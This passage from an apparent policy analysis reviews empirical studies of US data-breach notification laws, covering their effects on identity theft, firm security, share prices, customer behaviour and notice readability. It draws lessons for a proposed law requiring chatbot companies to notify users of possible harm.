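Theory can't settle whether notices do more good than harm, but economists have measured what happened after states passed breach-notification laws. Estimates of a basic law's effect on reported identity theft range from none to a fall of about 6%. Researchers disagree more sharply about individual provisions, such as deadlines and risk-of-harm thresholds, and have drawn opposite conclusions about them from similar data.

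### How the comparisons work

Most of the studies count identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency. These complaints nearly doubled, from about 154,000 in 2002 to 300,000 in 2008, while most states were passing breach laws. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the laws had made identity theft much worse.

States adopted the laws at different times, which allows a better comparison. California's took effect in 2003, eight more states followed in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and by the end of 2009 only five had no law. In each of those years, the states without a law gave some idea of what would have happened in the others without one.

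The simplest method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state that adopted a law with the change over the same period in a state that didn't. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) illustrates it with two neighbouring states. Colorado, which adopted its law in 2006, had 92.5 reports of identity theft per 100,000 residents that year and 89 the next. New Mexico had no law, and its rate rose from 83 to 87.5. Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 while New Mexico's rose by 4.5, so the estimated effect of the law is 8 fewer reports per 100,000 residents.

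The answer is right only if, without the law, Colorado's rate would have risen by as much as New Mexico's. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and it allows the two states to start at different levels. Researchers can check whether the rates changed at about the same pace before the law, but not whether they would have continued to without it.

To compare 50 states over many years, economists usually use a two-way fixed-effects model, a regression that adjusts for each state's normal level of identity theft and for nationwide changes from year to year. The estimated effect of the law is the amount by which reports in the adopting states differ from the level expected for that state and year.

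Some states have no good match. Kesari gives the example of Arizona and South Dakota, whose reports did not move in parallel. Synthetic control builds a match by combining several states. For Arizona, a researcher would look for a weighted average of states without a law (perhaps half of one state, 30% of another and 20% of a third) whose reports closely tracked Arizona's in the years before its law. This average is used to estimate what Arizona's reports would have been without the law, and the difference between the actual reports and the average afterwards is the estimated effect. The method needs a close match over many years, but the FTC series is only about 20 years long. It also needs states without a law, and none were left after 2018.

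Neither method is as good as an experiment, because states chose when to legislate. If a state passed its law because identity theft had just jumped, the rate might have fallen back without the law.

### How one estimate went from zero to 6%

The best-known estimate is from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), who found in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that breach-notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% between 2002 and 2009. In a draft they presented under the same title in 2008, they had found no significant effect.

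The 2008 draft covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia in half-year periods from 2002 to 2006. The estimated effect was very close to zero, but its standard error implies a margin of about 4% in either direction. It was too early to rule out a modest benefit, because only 28 states had a law by the end of 2006 and more than half of those laws had taken effect that year.

In a later draft, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti added data up to 2009, by which time 45 states had laws. They used the same kind of regression, with controls for income, unemployment, population, other fraud complaints, and laws on credit freezes and free credit reports. They now estimated a fall of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. They revised the estimate to 6.1% in the published paper.

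The result also depended on the choice of scale. The 5.7% fall comes from a model of percentage changes in the number of reports. A model of reports per 100,000 residents showed a fall of 4.1%, which was only marginally significant. The researchers reasonably preferred the percentage model because it fitted the data better. In the 2008 draft, a similar change of scale had made little difference, so the three extra years of data probably contributed more to the result than the new model did.

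Romanosky and colleagues also looked for other explanations. States with more identity theft were no quicker to pass laws, and the time from a bill's introduction to its taking effect varied from about ten weeks to two and a half years. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and other accidents. This evidence makes it less likely that the laws were a response to sudden jumps in crime. A new law might also get people talking about identity theft and lead them to report more of it. To adjust for this, the researchers counted mentions of the phrase in two newspapers in each state. The estimate held up after this adjustment, and also when they left out individual states and years.

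In the later draft, the effect was about 3% one year after adoption, with no clear effect at six or eighteen months. Nearly all of it came from the more urban states. The researchers classed some laws as stricter because they had a lower threshold for notice, covered more kinds of organisation and let people sue. These laws did no better than weaker ones. If notices work by informing people, a law that produces more notices should normally have a larger effect.

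The published abstract also describes the 6% as a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but the FTC figures count all identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. In the later draft, the researchers argue that a breach law should affect only breach-related theft, so any fall in the total must come from there. If so, the drop in the number of cases is the same either way, but it is a larger percentage of breach-related theft. A 6.1% fall in the total would mean a 17% fall in breach-related cases if breaches cause 35% of identity theft, and a fall of about half if they cause 12%.

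Surveys support both of those shares. In a 2006 survey for the FTC, 12% of victims traced the theft to a company, but 56% had no idea how it had happened. In a survey by Javelin, a research firm, companies had held the stolen information in 35% of cases with a known cause. A law that both warns customers and embarrasses companies could plausibly cut identity theft from breaches by 17%, but not by half, especially within a few years. The 6% estimate is therefore plausible only if breaches cause much more identity theft than victims can trace to them, which is possible but unproven.

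The researchers estimated the saving at about $87 million a year by multiplying the 5.7% reduction by roughly 239,000 annual reports and by $6,383, the average amount stolen per victim. This estimate counts only people who complained. The 2006 survey implied about 8.3 million victims in 2005, more than 30 for every complaint to the FTC that year. If the law reduced all identity theft by the same percentage, the saving would be around $3 billion. Any comparison of the laws' costs and benefits depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

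### A longer period and a smaller effect

Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, returned to the question with data on all 50 states from 2005 to 2017 (650 state-years). They first tried difference-in-differences on the number of reported breaches, but got a range from a 32% fall to a 52% rise, too wide to be useful. The states' trends were also not parallel.

They then used a multilevel Bayesian model, which lets each state have its own normal level but pulls the levels towards each other unless there is strong evidence that they differ. A small state with erratic figures is therefore less likely to distort the result. In this model, adopting a breach law reduced identity theft by 2.5%, give or take 3%. The 2011 estimate also showed a reduction, but this one is less than half as large and could be zero.

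Bisogni and Asghari point out that even a 2.5% fall could be substantial for the people the law is meant to help. In a 2009 survey, 11% of victims who knew how the thief had obtained their information blamed a data breach. If that share held for all victims, a 2.5% fall in all identity theft would be a fall of about 23% in breach-related theft. But the uncertainty would grow in proportion, from a margin of 3% to about 27%.

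One reason for the smaller estimate could be that the laws reached across state lines. A breach law protects a state's residents wherever the company is based. California's law required ChoicePoint, a data broker based near Atlanta, to notify Californians. Once a company has a system for notifying customers in one state, it can easily notify the rest. In 2005, eight states had breach laws, and about a third of US firms were in those states. By 2008, 40 states had them, and those states were home to 84% of firms. A state that passed a law after that may have added little to the protection its residents already had.

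All of the research in this area compares states with each other, which is a serious problem if California's law led national companies to protect everyone. In that case, identity theft would fall in states with and without laws alike, and the models would include that drop in the nationwide trend. The true effect of the laws could then be larger than any of these estimates.

The benefit of breach-notification laws is unlikely to be very large. In Bisogni and Asghari's model, a one-percentage-point rise in a state's property crime rate, which averages 2.8%, is associated with 11% more identity theft. The number of stolen records also matters, and by their account a single enormous breach can easily outweigh the benefit of having a law.

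### Which provisions made a difference

Legislators drafting a chatbot law would have to decide narrower questions, such as whether a company should also tell a regulator and whether it should be allowed to skip notification in minor cases. Two studies compare state breach-notification laws provision by provision.

Sullivan and Maniff (2016), in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, regressed identity theft on the provisions of each state's law, using data up to 2015. As Kesari summarises their results, states had less identity theft if companies had to tell a regulator or the credit agencies, or if victims could sue. They had more if the law included a risk-of-harm threshold, rules on encryption or a fixed deadline. These are correlations, and a state might, for example, have set a deadline because it already had a serious identity-theft problem.

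Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Reduce Medical Identity Theft?* (2022) examines California's 2016 standards for breach notices. It applies synthetic control to complaints that someone had used another person's identity to get medical care or make insurance claims. Kesari's 2023 article extends the approach to all the states and to FTC reports of every kind of identity theft from 2000 to 2020. It uses a version of synthetic control for laws that took effect at different times. This version balances the fit for each state against the fit for the average of all the states.

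The last column of the table shows how much, on average, the synthetic states differed from the real ones before the provision took effect; lower values mean a better match.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft | Change per 100,000 residents | Average mismatch beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic breach law | −5.55% | −4.50 | 0.113 |
| Report to a state regulator | −9.58% | −10.67 | 0.073 |
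| Notice to credit agencies | −7.71% | −10.43 | 0.021 |
| Fixed deadline | −9.32% | −7.88 | 0.459 |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.40% | −3.66 | 0.026 |
| Notice when encrypted data is stolen | −11.46% | −15.65 | 0.030 |
| No risk-of-harm threshold | +4.91% | +5.15 | 0.011 |

The provision on encrypted data covers only breaches in which the thief also takes the encryption key. Many of the exemptions for encrypted data did not address such breaches. Some states closed this gap by requiring notice, and the estimate of −11.46% is for that change.

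Kesari acknowledges that the method behind these figures does not produce ordinary confidence intervals, so nobody can say how likely it is that any one of them arose by chance. As a substitute, Kesari assigned imaginary laws to random states at random times, 500 times over, and compared the resulting "effects" with the real estimate. The real estimate was close to the tail of the distribution, which suggests that it was more than noise.

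Some of the synthetic matches are also poor. When Kesari dropped the worst-matched states, the estimated reduction from reporting to a regulator shrank from 10.1% (slightly above the figure in the table) to 6.0%. Arizona had an estimated drop of more than 100 reports per 100,000 residents, about nine times the average. According to Kesari's timeline, Arizona's rule took effect only in August 2018, which left little time for an effect that large. Excluding such extreme cases gives an estimate of 8.4%. Every version shows a reduction, but 6% looks like a safer estimate than 10%.

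The estimate for deadlines is weaker still, with by far the worst average mismatch in the table. Of the 19 states in Kesari's timeline that set a deadline, 15 did so in 2016 or later, close to the end of the data. Early notice probably helps victims, but this estimate is little evidence of that.

Kesari's claim that the method isolates each provision is also doubtful, because states often adopted several together. On 1 July 2014, Florida began requiring reports to a regulator, notices to credit agencies and a fixed deadline. Alabama and Arizona each introduced the same three provisions together in 2018. The model adjusts for internet access, age, race, education and credit-card use, but not for the other provisions. Some of the estimates therefore partly measure the same event, so adding them up would be wrong. The six negative figures in the table total 47%, a reduction no state could expect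 from better notices.

The encryption figure is hard to believe. If breaches cause 30% of identity theft, an 11.46% fall in the total means that the change prevented more than a third of all breach-related cases. Thefts of encrypted data together with the key can't have been that common. The change might also have pushed companies to encrypt more data and guard the keys better, as California's legislators hoped, but its true effect is probably a good deal smaller than 11.46%.

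### Why fewer exemptions might mean more reports

Kesari found that identity-theft reports rose by about 5% in states where companies had to notify people even of low-risk breaches. This is the study's most surprising result, because one would expect those states to do better when companies can't avoid sending a notice by playing down the danger.

More notices could lead to more reports even if the number of crimes hasn't changed. Someone who gets a letter about a breach may check their accounts, find an old fraud and complain to the FTC. Kesari raises this possibility but thinks the evidence for it is weak, partly because reports did not rise when states passed their first breach laws. That is reasonable, but a first law might also prevent some crimes, which could offset any increase in reporting.

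Kesari favors an explanation based on what companies do to earn the exemption. The systems a company needs for the required investigation may improve its overall security. The prospect of avoiding a damaging notice might also lead it to protect data better from the start. Notice fatigue is another possible explanation.

The result may also depend on which states happen to lack a threshold. Kesari's timeline lists only eight jurisdictions without one, and the analysis leaves out California because earlier data were unavailable. Five of the other seven (Georgia, Illinois, New York, Tennessee and Texas) adopted the rule between July 2005 and January 2006. If something else raised identity theft in a few of those states in the following years, the increase could appear in the model as an effect of the missing threshold.

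Kesari values each report at $6,900 in losses and lost time and estimates the national cost of having no threshold at $345 million. That total appears to be a mistake, because the formula behind the other figures gives about $117 million. The $345 million figure matches an increase of 15.15 reports per 100,000 residents, but the estimated increase was 5.15.

Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite, with more identity theft in states that had a threshold. Their results also differ from Kesari's on deadlines and encryption. Kesari attributes the differences to the five extra years of data and the change of method. That may be true, but then the results for three of the six provisions depend on the years and method a study uses. The two studies agree that identity theft was lower where companies had to tell a regulator or a credit agency, which is the most dependable finding about individual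 provisions.

It is less clear why telling a regulator helps. Kesari treats it as mitigation, arguing that an attorney general may be better than a company at reaching and advising the public. But it could equally be deterrence, if companies improve their security for fear of an investigation, and Kesari accepts that the data can't separate the two. The largest estimate in the table, for encrypted data, also fits prevention better than mitigation. So the figures don't really support Kesari's broader conclusion that these laws work mainly by helping consumers protect themselves.

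Bisogni and Asghari found no further fall in identity theft in states where the attorney general published the notices. This is compatible with Kesari's result if companies care more about a regulator's attention than about appearing on a public list.

### The case that the laws did nothing

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), by contrast, found in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* that the laws reduced neither the number nor the size of breaches. They used a two-way difference-in-differences analysis, and also found no longer-term fall in the misuse of data after breaches. These results held across time periods and types of firm, breach and law. According to Kesari, an earlier version of the paper also showed no effect on reports of identity theft.

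They describe their results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the margin of error around zero is narrow enough to rule out all but small effects. This makes the study stronger evidence against the laws than the earlier failures to find a benefit, which may only reflect noisy data. In the 2008 draft by Romanosky and colleagues, for example, the law might have done anything from reducing theft by 4% to raising it by 4%.

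Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that the laws failed because standards differ between states and too little of the information reaches the public. They think a single federal law might do better. Kesari concludes nearly the opposite, that Congress should leave states free to experiment, and argues that a federal law that merely copied the basic state requirement would achieve little. Kesari writes that there is little evidence that the basic requirement affected identity theft, despite the article's estimate of −5.55%, and so seems to trust that estimate less than the table suggests.

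### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. If a notice leads people to freeze their credit, identity theft will fall while the number of breaches stays the same. A null result for breaches is therefore evidence against deterrence but not against mitigation. Greenwood and Vaaler's result on misuse is stronger evidence that the laws didn't reduce harm, because both deterrence and mitigation should reduce misuse.

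Counting breaches can also mislead because the laws themselves bring breaches to light. Suppose a state has 1,000 breaches a year and the public learns of 400. A new law makes companies more careful, so breaches fall to 900, but it also makes them disclose more, so the public learns of 44% instead of 40%. The count is still about 400, so a researcher would find no effect, however precise the estimate, even though the law had prevented 100 breaches.

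There is good evidence that disclosure increases after these laws pass. In Bisogni and Asghari's model, known breaches rose by 11% after a state passed a law, and by 28% where the attorney general published the notices, each give or take 12%. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches because a company's breaches often enter the statistics only once a law forces it to disclose them. The objection considerably weakens Greenwood and Vaaler's result on the number of breaches, but it is less clear that increased disclosure explains their result on misuse.

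Reports of identity theft have a milder version of the same problem. If only about 3% of victims complain to the FTC, a small change in how often they complain can hide a real change in identity theft. A law that cut identity theft by 6% but raised the share of victims who complain from 3% to 3.2% would appear to have done nothing. This bias makes the laws look less effective than they are, so it can't explain why some researchers found a benefit.

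The two-way fixed-effects model can give misleading estimates when states adopt laws at different times, because it sometimes compares states that are just adopting a law with states that already have one. Suppose one state passed its law in 2005 and another in 2008, and the effect grows as companies improve their security. In 2008, identity theft reports fall by 4 per 100,000 in the early state, as its law reaches its full effect, and by 2 in the late state. The comparison suggests that the late state's law raised reports by 2 per 100,000, although both laws reduced them.

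If the effect fades instead, the model overstates it. Reports rise again in states that adopted early as people stop paying attention, which makes the laws in states that adopted later look more effective than they are. Romanosky and colleagues used this kind of model and found some signs of fading, so their 6% estimate may be too high. Greenwood and Vaaler's approach could err in either direction for the same reason. Kesari avoids the problem by comparing only with states that have not yet adopted the provision, but few such states remain in the later years.

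A basic breach-notification law probably reduced identity theft by somewhere between 0% and 6%. The evidence that any particular provision adds much more is weak, though it is somewhat stronger for requiring reports to regulators and credit agencies.

### Applying the results to chatbots

These percentages don't apply directly to a chatbot law. Identity theft is convenient to study because it leaves a record, such as a loan the victim never took out, and because the FTC counts complaints the same way for every state. A victim who sees the record has little doubt that something is wrong. Psychological harm from a chatbot often has no single event to count. A user in a delusional spiral is unlikely to complain, and a doctor who later treated the user would have to judge how much the chatbot contributed.

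General health statistics would not solve this. If chatbots contributed to 1% of a state's psychiatric emergencies and notices prevented a tenth of those, the total would fall by 0.1%. The 5.7% estimate for breach laws had a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a 0.1% drop would be too small to detect by comparing states, even if it mattered a great deal to the people concerned.

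Identity theft is also unusually easy to block, since a credit freeze stops most new accounts even if the victim doesn't fully understand the threat. No comparable step stops a false belief about oneself or one's family, so notices about delusional spirals might be less effective than breach notices.

Comparing states would also be less useful, because a large AI company generally offers the same chatbot across the country. If it responded to California's SB 1119 by changing its detection systems everywhere, children in other states would benefit too, and the comparison would show no effect. Complaints would also be a misleading measure in the early years. People often first learn from a notice that a chatbot may have misled them, so a successful law would almost certainly increase the number of people reporting harm at first.

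The breach studies' agreement on regulator reports supports requiring companies to report incidents to an authority as well as to the affected user. The studies contradict each other on whether to excuse companies from notifying users in low-risk cases, so the argument for a risk-of-harm threshold has to be based on the drawbacks of false alarms instead.

Researchers may be able to avoid the weaknesses of these studies when they study chatbots. Kesari urges governments to use randomised trials in privacy regulation, for instance when they audit companies' data security. An AI company could run such a trial more easily than a state, because it would send the notices itself. It would be wrong to withhold a warning about a dangerous dose for the sake of an experiment. But in borderline cases, where nobody knows whether a notice helps, the company could send one to a random half of the users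 and ask all of them a month later what they believed and had done.

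## Studies of companies: does forced disclosure make them more careful?

Identity theft can fall because customers protect themselves or because companies guard their data better, so the state figures can't show whether breach laws deter carelessness. Other researchers have studied the companies directly. Some checked whether firms improved their security once a law required them to disclose breaches, and others measured how disclosure affected a firm's share price and sales. The measured improvement in security is small. Ordinary customers also punish firms only slightly, and most return within about three months.

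### Security before and after a law

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, judged companies' security by the age of their web-server software, the program that sends a website to its visitors. Hackers regularly find holes in this software, and updates close them. Installing an update takes work and may take the site offline for a while, so a company that runs old software is probably neglecting other parts of its security too. Most servers send their software version to anyone who visits, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, has stored this information since before the first breach law. Murciano-Goroff could use these records to work out how old each company's software was, month by month.

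The study compares firms in California, which passed its law in 2002, with firms elsewhere. A national retailer based in Ohio would also have had Californian customers to notify, so Murciano-Goroff kept only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and dropped firms in the three neighbouring states. That left about 14,000 company websites running Apache, the most popular server program, which did not update itself.

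After the law, the Californian firms ran software that was 0.33 months newer than it would otherwise have been. That is about ten days, or 1.7% of the software's average age of 19 months. The version number was hidden in about a tenth of the observations, and if all of those firms had the latest software, the effect rises to 2.7%. Firms using Microsoft's server program showed no significant change, but their servers displayed only major versions, so smaller updates would not have appeared in the data.

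Running software that is ten days newer does little to prevent hacking. In a separate analysis of about 173,000 Apache sites, 423 of which suffered a publicly known hack, Murciano-Goroff found that sites with older software were hacked more often. The paper reports that the odds rise 18.5% for each extra month of age. But the regression uses the logarithm of age, so the 18.5% applies to software nearly three times as old. On that reading, software that is 1.7% newer lowers the odds of a hack by about 0.3%, even if the age of the software explains all of the extra hacking.

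Murciano-Goroff also reports a much larger effect, of 6.6% to 7.9%, in firms with more than 250 employees, but that figure looks like an error. In the regression, software became 0.49 months newer in small firms and about 1.5 months newer in large ones, yet the average for all firms was only 0.33 months, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The numbers would fit if the sign on the large-firm figure were wrong and about 15% of the firms were large, which would mean that large firms' software became older after the law.

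The study may still understate deterrence. A florist in 2003 kept little customer data behind its website, so it had much less to lose than a company with millions of records. Firms in other states may also have reacted to California's law, which would shrink the measured difference. But every firm under the law was in California, so any other change there in those years could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

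Companies seem to respond more clearly to the exemption for encrypted data. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals in states with breach laws encrypted more of their data.

Evidence is split on whether breach notification laws reduce the number of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) followed individual firms as states adopted these laws and found a significant drop in breaches, especially among firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Firms under a law were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls, as one would expect if the laws deter carelessness.

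Greenwood and Vaaler found no such drop in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*. They counted breaches using a public database that begins in 2005, two years after California's law took effect, so they could not compare breaches before and after the most influential law. Because breach laws also bring more breaches to light, the drop in the firm-level study is the more impressive result, unless firms under a law also got better at hiding breaches.

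### What investors and lenders do

Economists measure how investors react with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the rest of the market. In an early example, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found a significant fall on the day a company announced a privacy breach. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, put that fall at 0.6% and cite another early study that found a fall of 2.1% within two days. For a company worth $10 billion, those falls would be $60 million and $210 million.

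Goel and Shawky (2014) compared breach announcements from before and after the federal and state notification laws and found that announcements made after the laws caused significantly smaller falls in share prices. Investors may have become used to breaches, much as customers do in the model by Romanosky and colleagues. Or the laws may have changed which breaches people heard about. If only the worst breaches became public before the laws, and many minor ones did afterwards, the average fall would shrink even if investors reacted to serious breaches as strongly as before.

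Publicity greatly affects how much companies lose. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022), Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz studied US announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the Wall Street Journal to measure how much news there was each day. The median company lost $347 million in market value when it announced on a day with an average amount of news. On days one standard deviation busier, the median loss was $85 million, about three-quarters less.

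Social media seems to increase the fall in a company's share price after a data breach. Rosati, Deeney and colleagues (2019) examined 87 breaches at listed US companies in *Social Media and Stock Price Reaction to Data Breach Announcements*. According to Security Magazine's *Social media exposure can exacerbate the negative impact of a data breach*, exposure on social media was associated with an extra fall of 1.2% on average, and of 5.2% when the company disclosed the breach on its own Twitter account. This may be partly because worse breaches attract more tweets.

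Huang and Wang found that banks also treat breached companies worse than similar firms, charging them higher interest, demanding collateral more often and attaching more conditions to their loans. These effects grew after states passed notification laws, the opposite of Goel and Shawky's result for shares. A loan can run for years, so a finance director has reason to care about a breach long after it is announced.

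Ashraf and Sunder (2023) argue in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* that breach laws lower shareholders' risk by pushing managers to take real steps against cyberattacks. If they are right, investors expect the laws to work better than the ten-day improvement in server software suggests.

### Whether customers leave

If disclosure damages a company's reputation, lost customers should be the most obvious sign. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, using one of the largest retail breaches. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the tills of Home Depot, the largest US home-improvement chain. The journalist Brian Krebs broke the news on 2 September, apparently before the company knew.

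The breach affected every Home Depot store, so the researchers had no unaffected stores to use as a comparison. Instead, they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 stores farther away, using 20 weeks of debit-card sales from a large bank. An angry customer with a Lowe's nearby could easily switch, while one without would probably keep shopping at Home Depot. Sales and visits at the two groups of stores did not diverge after the news.

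Hydari and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that the main mechanism behind breach laws may not work. The margin of error on sales includes a fall of 16%, and the more precise estimate for visits still allows a fall of about 5%. Home Depot took about $80 billion a year in its stores, so a lasting 5% loss would have cost it $4 billion a year, enough to get its board's attention. The comparison would also miss customers who cut back at every Home Depot, since both groups of stores would have lost that business equally.

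According to the study, the thieves used a variant of the malware from the breach at Target a year earlier, which had been front-page news. Target's embarrassment had apparently not led Home Depot to protect its own tills.

Studies with finer data find that customers do react, but only briefly. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* examines a breach at an Indian food-delivery platform. Digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash immediately afterwards, but the gap had disappeared three months later. If the gap closed at a steady pace, the total loss was about 1% of a year's digital payments. Few customers left the platform, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. In *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, Molitor found that a hospitality company's revenue fell for about two months after it disclosed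 a breach of 380 million records, and then recovered.

Some customers change how they deal with a company without leaving it. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) used the purchase records of a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which had been breached. Affected customers spent less than unaffected ones, but many moved to the retailer's other channels, so the company kept part of the spending that the breached channel lost. The most loyal customers reacted least.

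Even a deeply embarrassing breach at a website for people seeking extramarital affairs did not drive all its users away. Because all users learned of the breach at once, Turjeman and Feinberg (2024), in *When the Data Are Out*, compared them with earlier users whose activity had followed a similar course. After the news, users searched and sent messages less, and became notably more likely to delete their photos, according to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019). Deleting photos is a sensible precaution, so users seem to have been limiting the harm to themselves more than punishing the company.

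Medical data may be an exception. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes research that used location records from a quarter of Seattle's population. After a breach of medical data, 77% of the consumers studied cut their visits by 18%, and the effect was still present ten months later. About 9% switched to another provider. The reaction was strongest among disadvantaged people, including those with a greater need for care, so the lost visits may have deprived patients of treatment as well as punishing the company. People tell chatbots about their health and relationships, so this study is a closer comparison than Home Depot.

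Customers who come back may not have forgiven the company. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* notes that people may keep using a platform after a breach because leaving is too much trouble. In the research behind The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches*, a third of customers returned without changing their passwords, and more than half returned after making some changes. At most about one in six stayed away. These were the frightened customers, while the angry ones complained.

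### Late, hidden and well-timed notices

A company that expects disclosure to hurt it can reduce the damage by disclosing less, later or more quietly, and researchers have found signs of all three.

Bisogni and colleagues estimated how many breaches never become public. In 2014, four states published the breach letters that companies sent to their attorneys general. Those states had 14% of US firms but accounted for about 40% of the breaches on a leading public list, which suggests that many breaches in other states never became public. The researchers then modelled the number of known breaches per firm in each state and industry, and compared states with different rules.

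| Rule in the state | Difference in known breaches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general publishes the notices | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| Companies must tell credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Companies may skip notice if harm is unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% |

They estimate that if every state had the strictest version of these rules, the public would have known of 1,264 breaches in 2015 instead of 781. The gap of 483 is uncertain, partly because the list assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, while the laws apply based on where the customer lives. Companies had disclosed about three-quarters of the missing breaches to someone, but the public never found out. The rest fell under the risk-of-harm exemption, which companies may legally use. Neither group includes breaches that a company concealed unlawfully or never detected, so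 the true number of hidden breaches must be higher.

The study also hints that some companies aren't looking for breaches. Retailers and other general businesses had the lowest rate of known breaches of any sector, between 2 and 12 times lower than the others. But hacking made up an unusually large share of their known breaches, and accidents such as misdirected emails an unusually small one. Shops are unlikely to send fewer misdirected emails than hospitals, and Bisogni and colleagues think many of these firms fail to detect their breaches.

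Notices also arrive late. In the four states' letters from 2014, companies notified people an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after the breach itself. More than half of the wait came before the company discovered the breach, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten that part. The 44 days are harder to excuse, although a company needs some time to find out whose data is missing.

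Some companies also time their announcements to busy news days. Foerderer and Schuetz found that firms announced 4.4% more breaches on days when they could predict heavy news, such as days with scheduled events. The increase is small, so most companies probably don't do this. But the practice was more common for severe breaches and for those that were the company's own fault, which are the most important for a law to deter. The researchers recommend giving companies as little leeway as possible, since a longer deadline leaves more days to choose from (Technical University of Munich, 2022). In *Data Breaches*, Gao and Powell (2024) found a related tactic in US data from 2005 to 2022. Managers used "confounding strategies", which obscure the market's reaction to a breach with other events. They did so more often when the breach was severe, and the strategies reduced the fall in the share price.

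Breach laws may even encourage managers to withhold other bad news. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that a company's risk of a sudden share-price crash rose after its state adopted such a law. They suggest that managers hold back other bad news because they fear the market will overreact to a compulsory breach announcement, and that this news builds up until it all comes out at once. The effect was stronger where managers had more to gain from secrecy or more opportunity for it. This finding is in tension with Ashraf and Sunder's view that the laws make shares safer, though a law could reduce everyday risk and still make rare crashes more likely.

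Managers can also protect themselves instead of their customers. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2024) presents evidence that they sell their own shares to hedge against breach news when disclosure laws are weakly enforced. A manager who has sold shares has less to lose from the announcement, and so less reason to prevent the next breach.

### What would deter a chatbot developer

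Notices would pressure a chatbot company to be more careful only if customers were able and willing to leave, the notices became public, or the notices made lawsuits easier to win. The breach studies support some of these conditions much more strongly than others.

The risk of losing customers is the least promising source of deterrence. Home Depot's customers could switch stores by driving three miles, yet the data showed no exodus, so users of general-purpose chatbots may stay too, even though switching takes only a few minutes. Users of companion chatbots may find it much harder to leave, since a rival product doesn't have the character they are attached to. The loss would also be small if few users were notified. If one user in 10,000 received such a notice each year and a third of those left for good, the company would lose about 0.003% of its users a year. The Seattle study suggests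 that people react more strongly when the matter is intimate, but even if every notified user left, the loss would be only 0.01%.

The evidence for publicity is much stronger. The same kind of breach cost companies about four times as much on an ordinary news day as on a busy one, and social media seems to have added to the loss. But private letters don't reliably become public. Bisogni and colleagues looked at states where the press could learn of a breach only from customers, or from an attorney general who didn't publish notices. The median breach that became known there involved 2,929 or 6,000 records, depending on the state's rules, and was larger than in states with other routes to publicity. It seems to take thousands of letters before someone calls a reporter, and each chatbot notice would go to one person. So a chatbot law that relied on publicity would need a regulator to publish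 the notices in some anonymous form, or at least the number each company sent. A fixed deadline would also help, because it would stop companies from holding their worst totals until a busy news week.

Studies of data breaches have found little benefit from letting customers sue. Bisogni and colleagues found that companies did not disclose significantly more breaches where customers could sue over a missing notice, and Greenwood and Vaaler found that breaches did not fall under laws with that right. One reason is that the cases often fail early. According to *Avoiding the Siren Call of the Clock* (2025), courts tend to dismiss them because the statute gives customers no right to sue or because the harm is too speculative. That is changing as courts recognise more kinds of claims and harms, and a very large number of courts considered late notices in 2024. Most of the studies use data from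 before this shift, so they may understate the current effect of lawsuits.

People harmed by chatbots could also have stronger lawsuits than victims of data breaches. Breach victims often have to argue that a stranger might misuse their stolen data in the future, whereas someone who went to hospital after following a chatbot's advice has a medical record. It is difficult to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, but a notice could help a great deal by identifying the conversation and showing that the company considered the answer potentially harmful. The threat of such lawsuits is the most plausible way for notices to make chatbot companies more careful, but this argument relies on differences between the two kinds of case, and the breach studies offer little direct support for it.

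## What breach notices say and whether readers understand them

Breach letters are often long, vague and hard to read, and a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep its wording vague. Researchers have analysed hundreds of these letters but have run far fewer experiments on whether better wording would help people understand them.

### Long words and buried advice

The most detailed analysis of breach notices is *You ‘Might’ Be Affected* (2019). Zou, Danino and colleagues took every notice from the first half of 2018 in the public database of Maryland's attorney general, removed duplicates and files without a letter to consumers, and analysed a random 161 of the remaining 326. Companies had sent 154 of the 161 by post.

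On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores for easier text, the median letter scored 46.7. The scale classes 97% of the letters as "difficult" or "fairly difficult". A related formula uses the same two ingredients, sentence length and word length, to estimate the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

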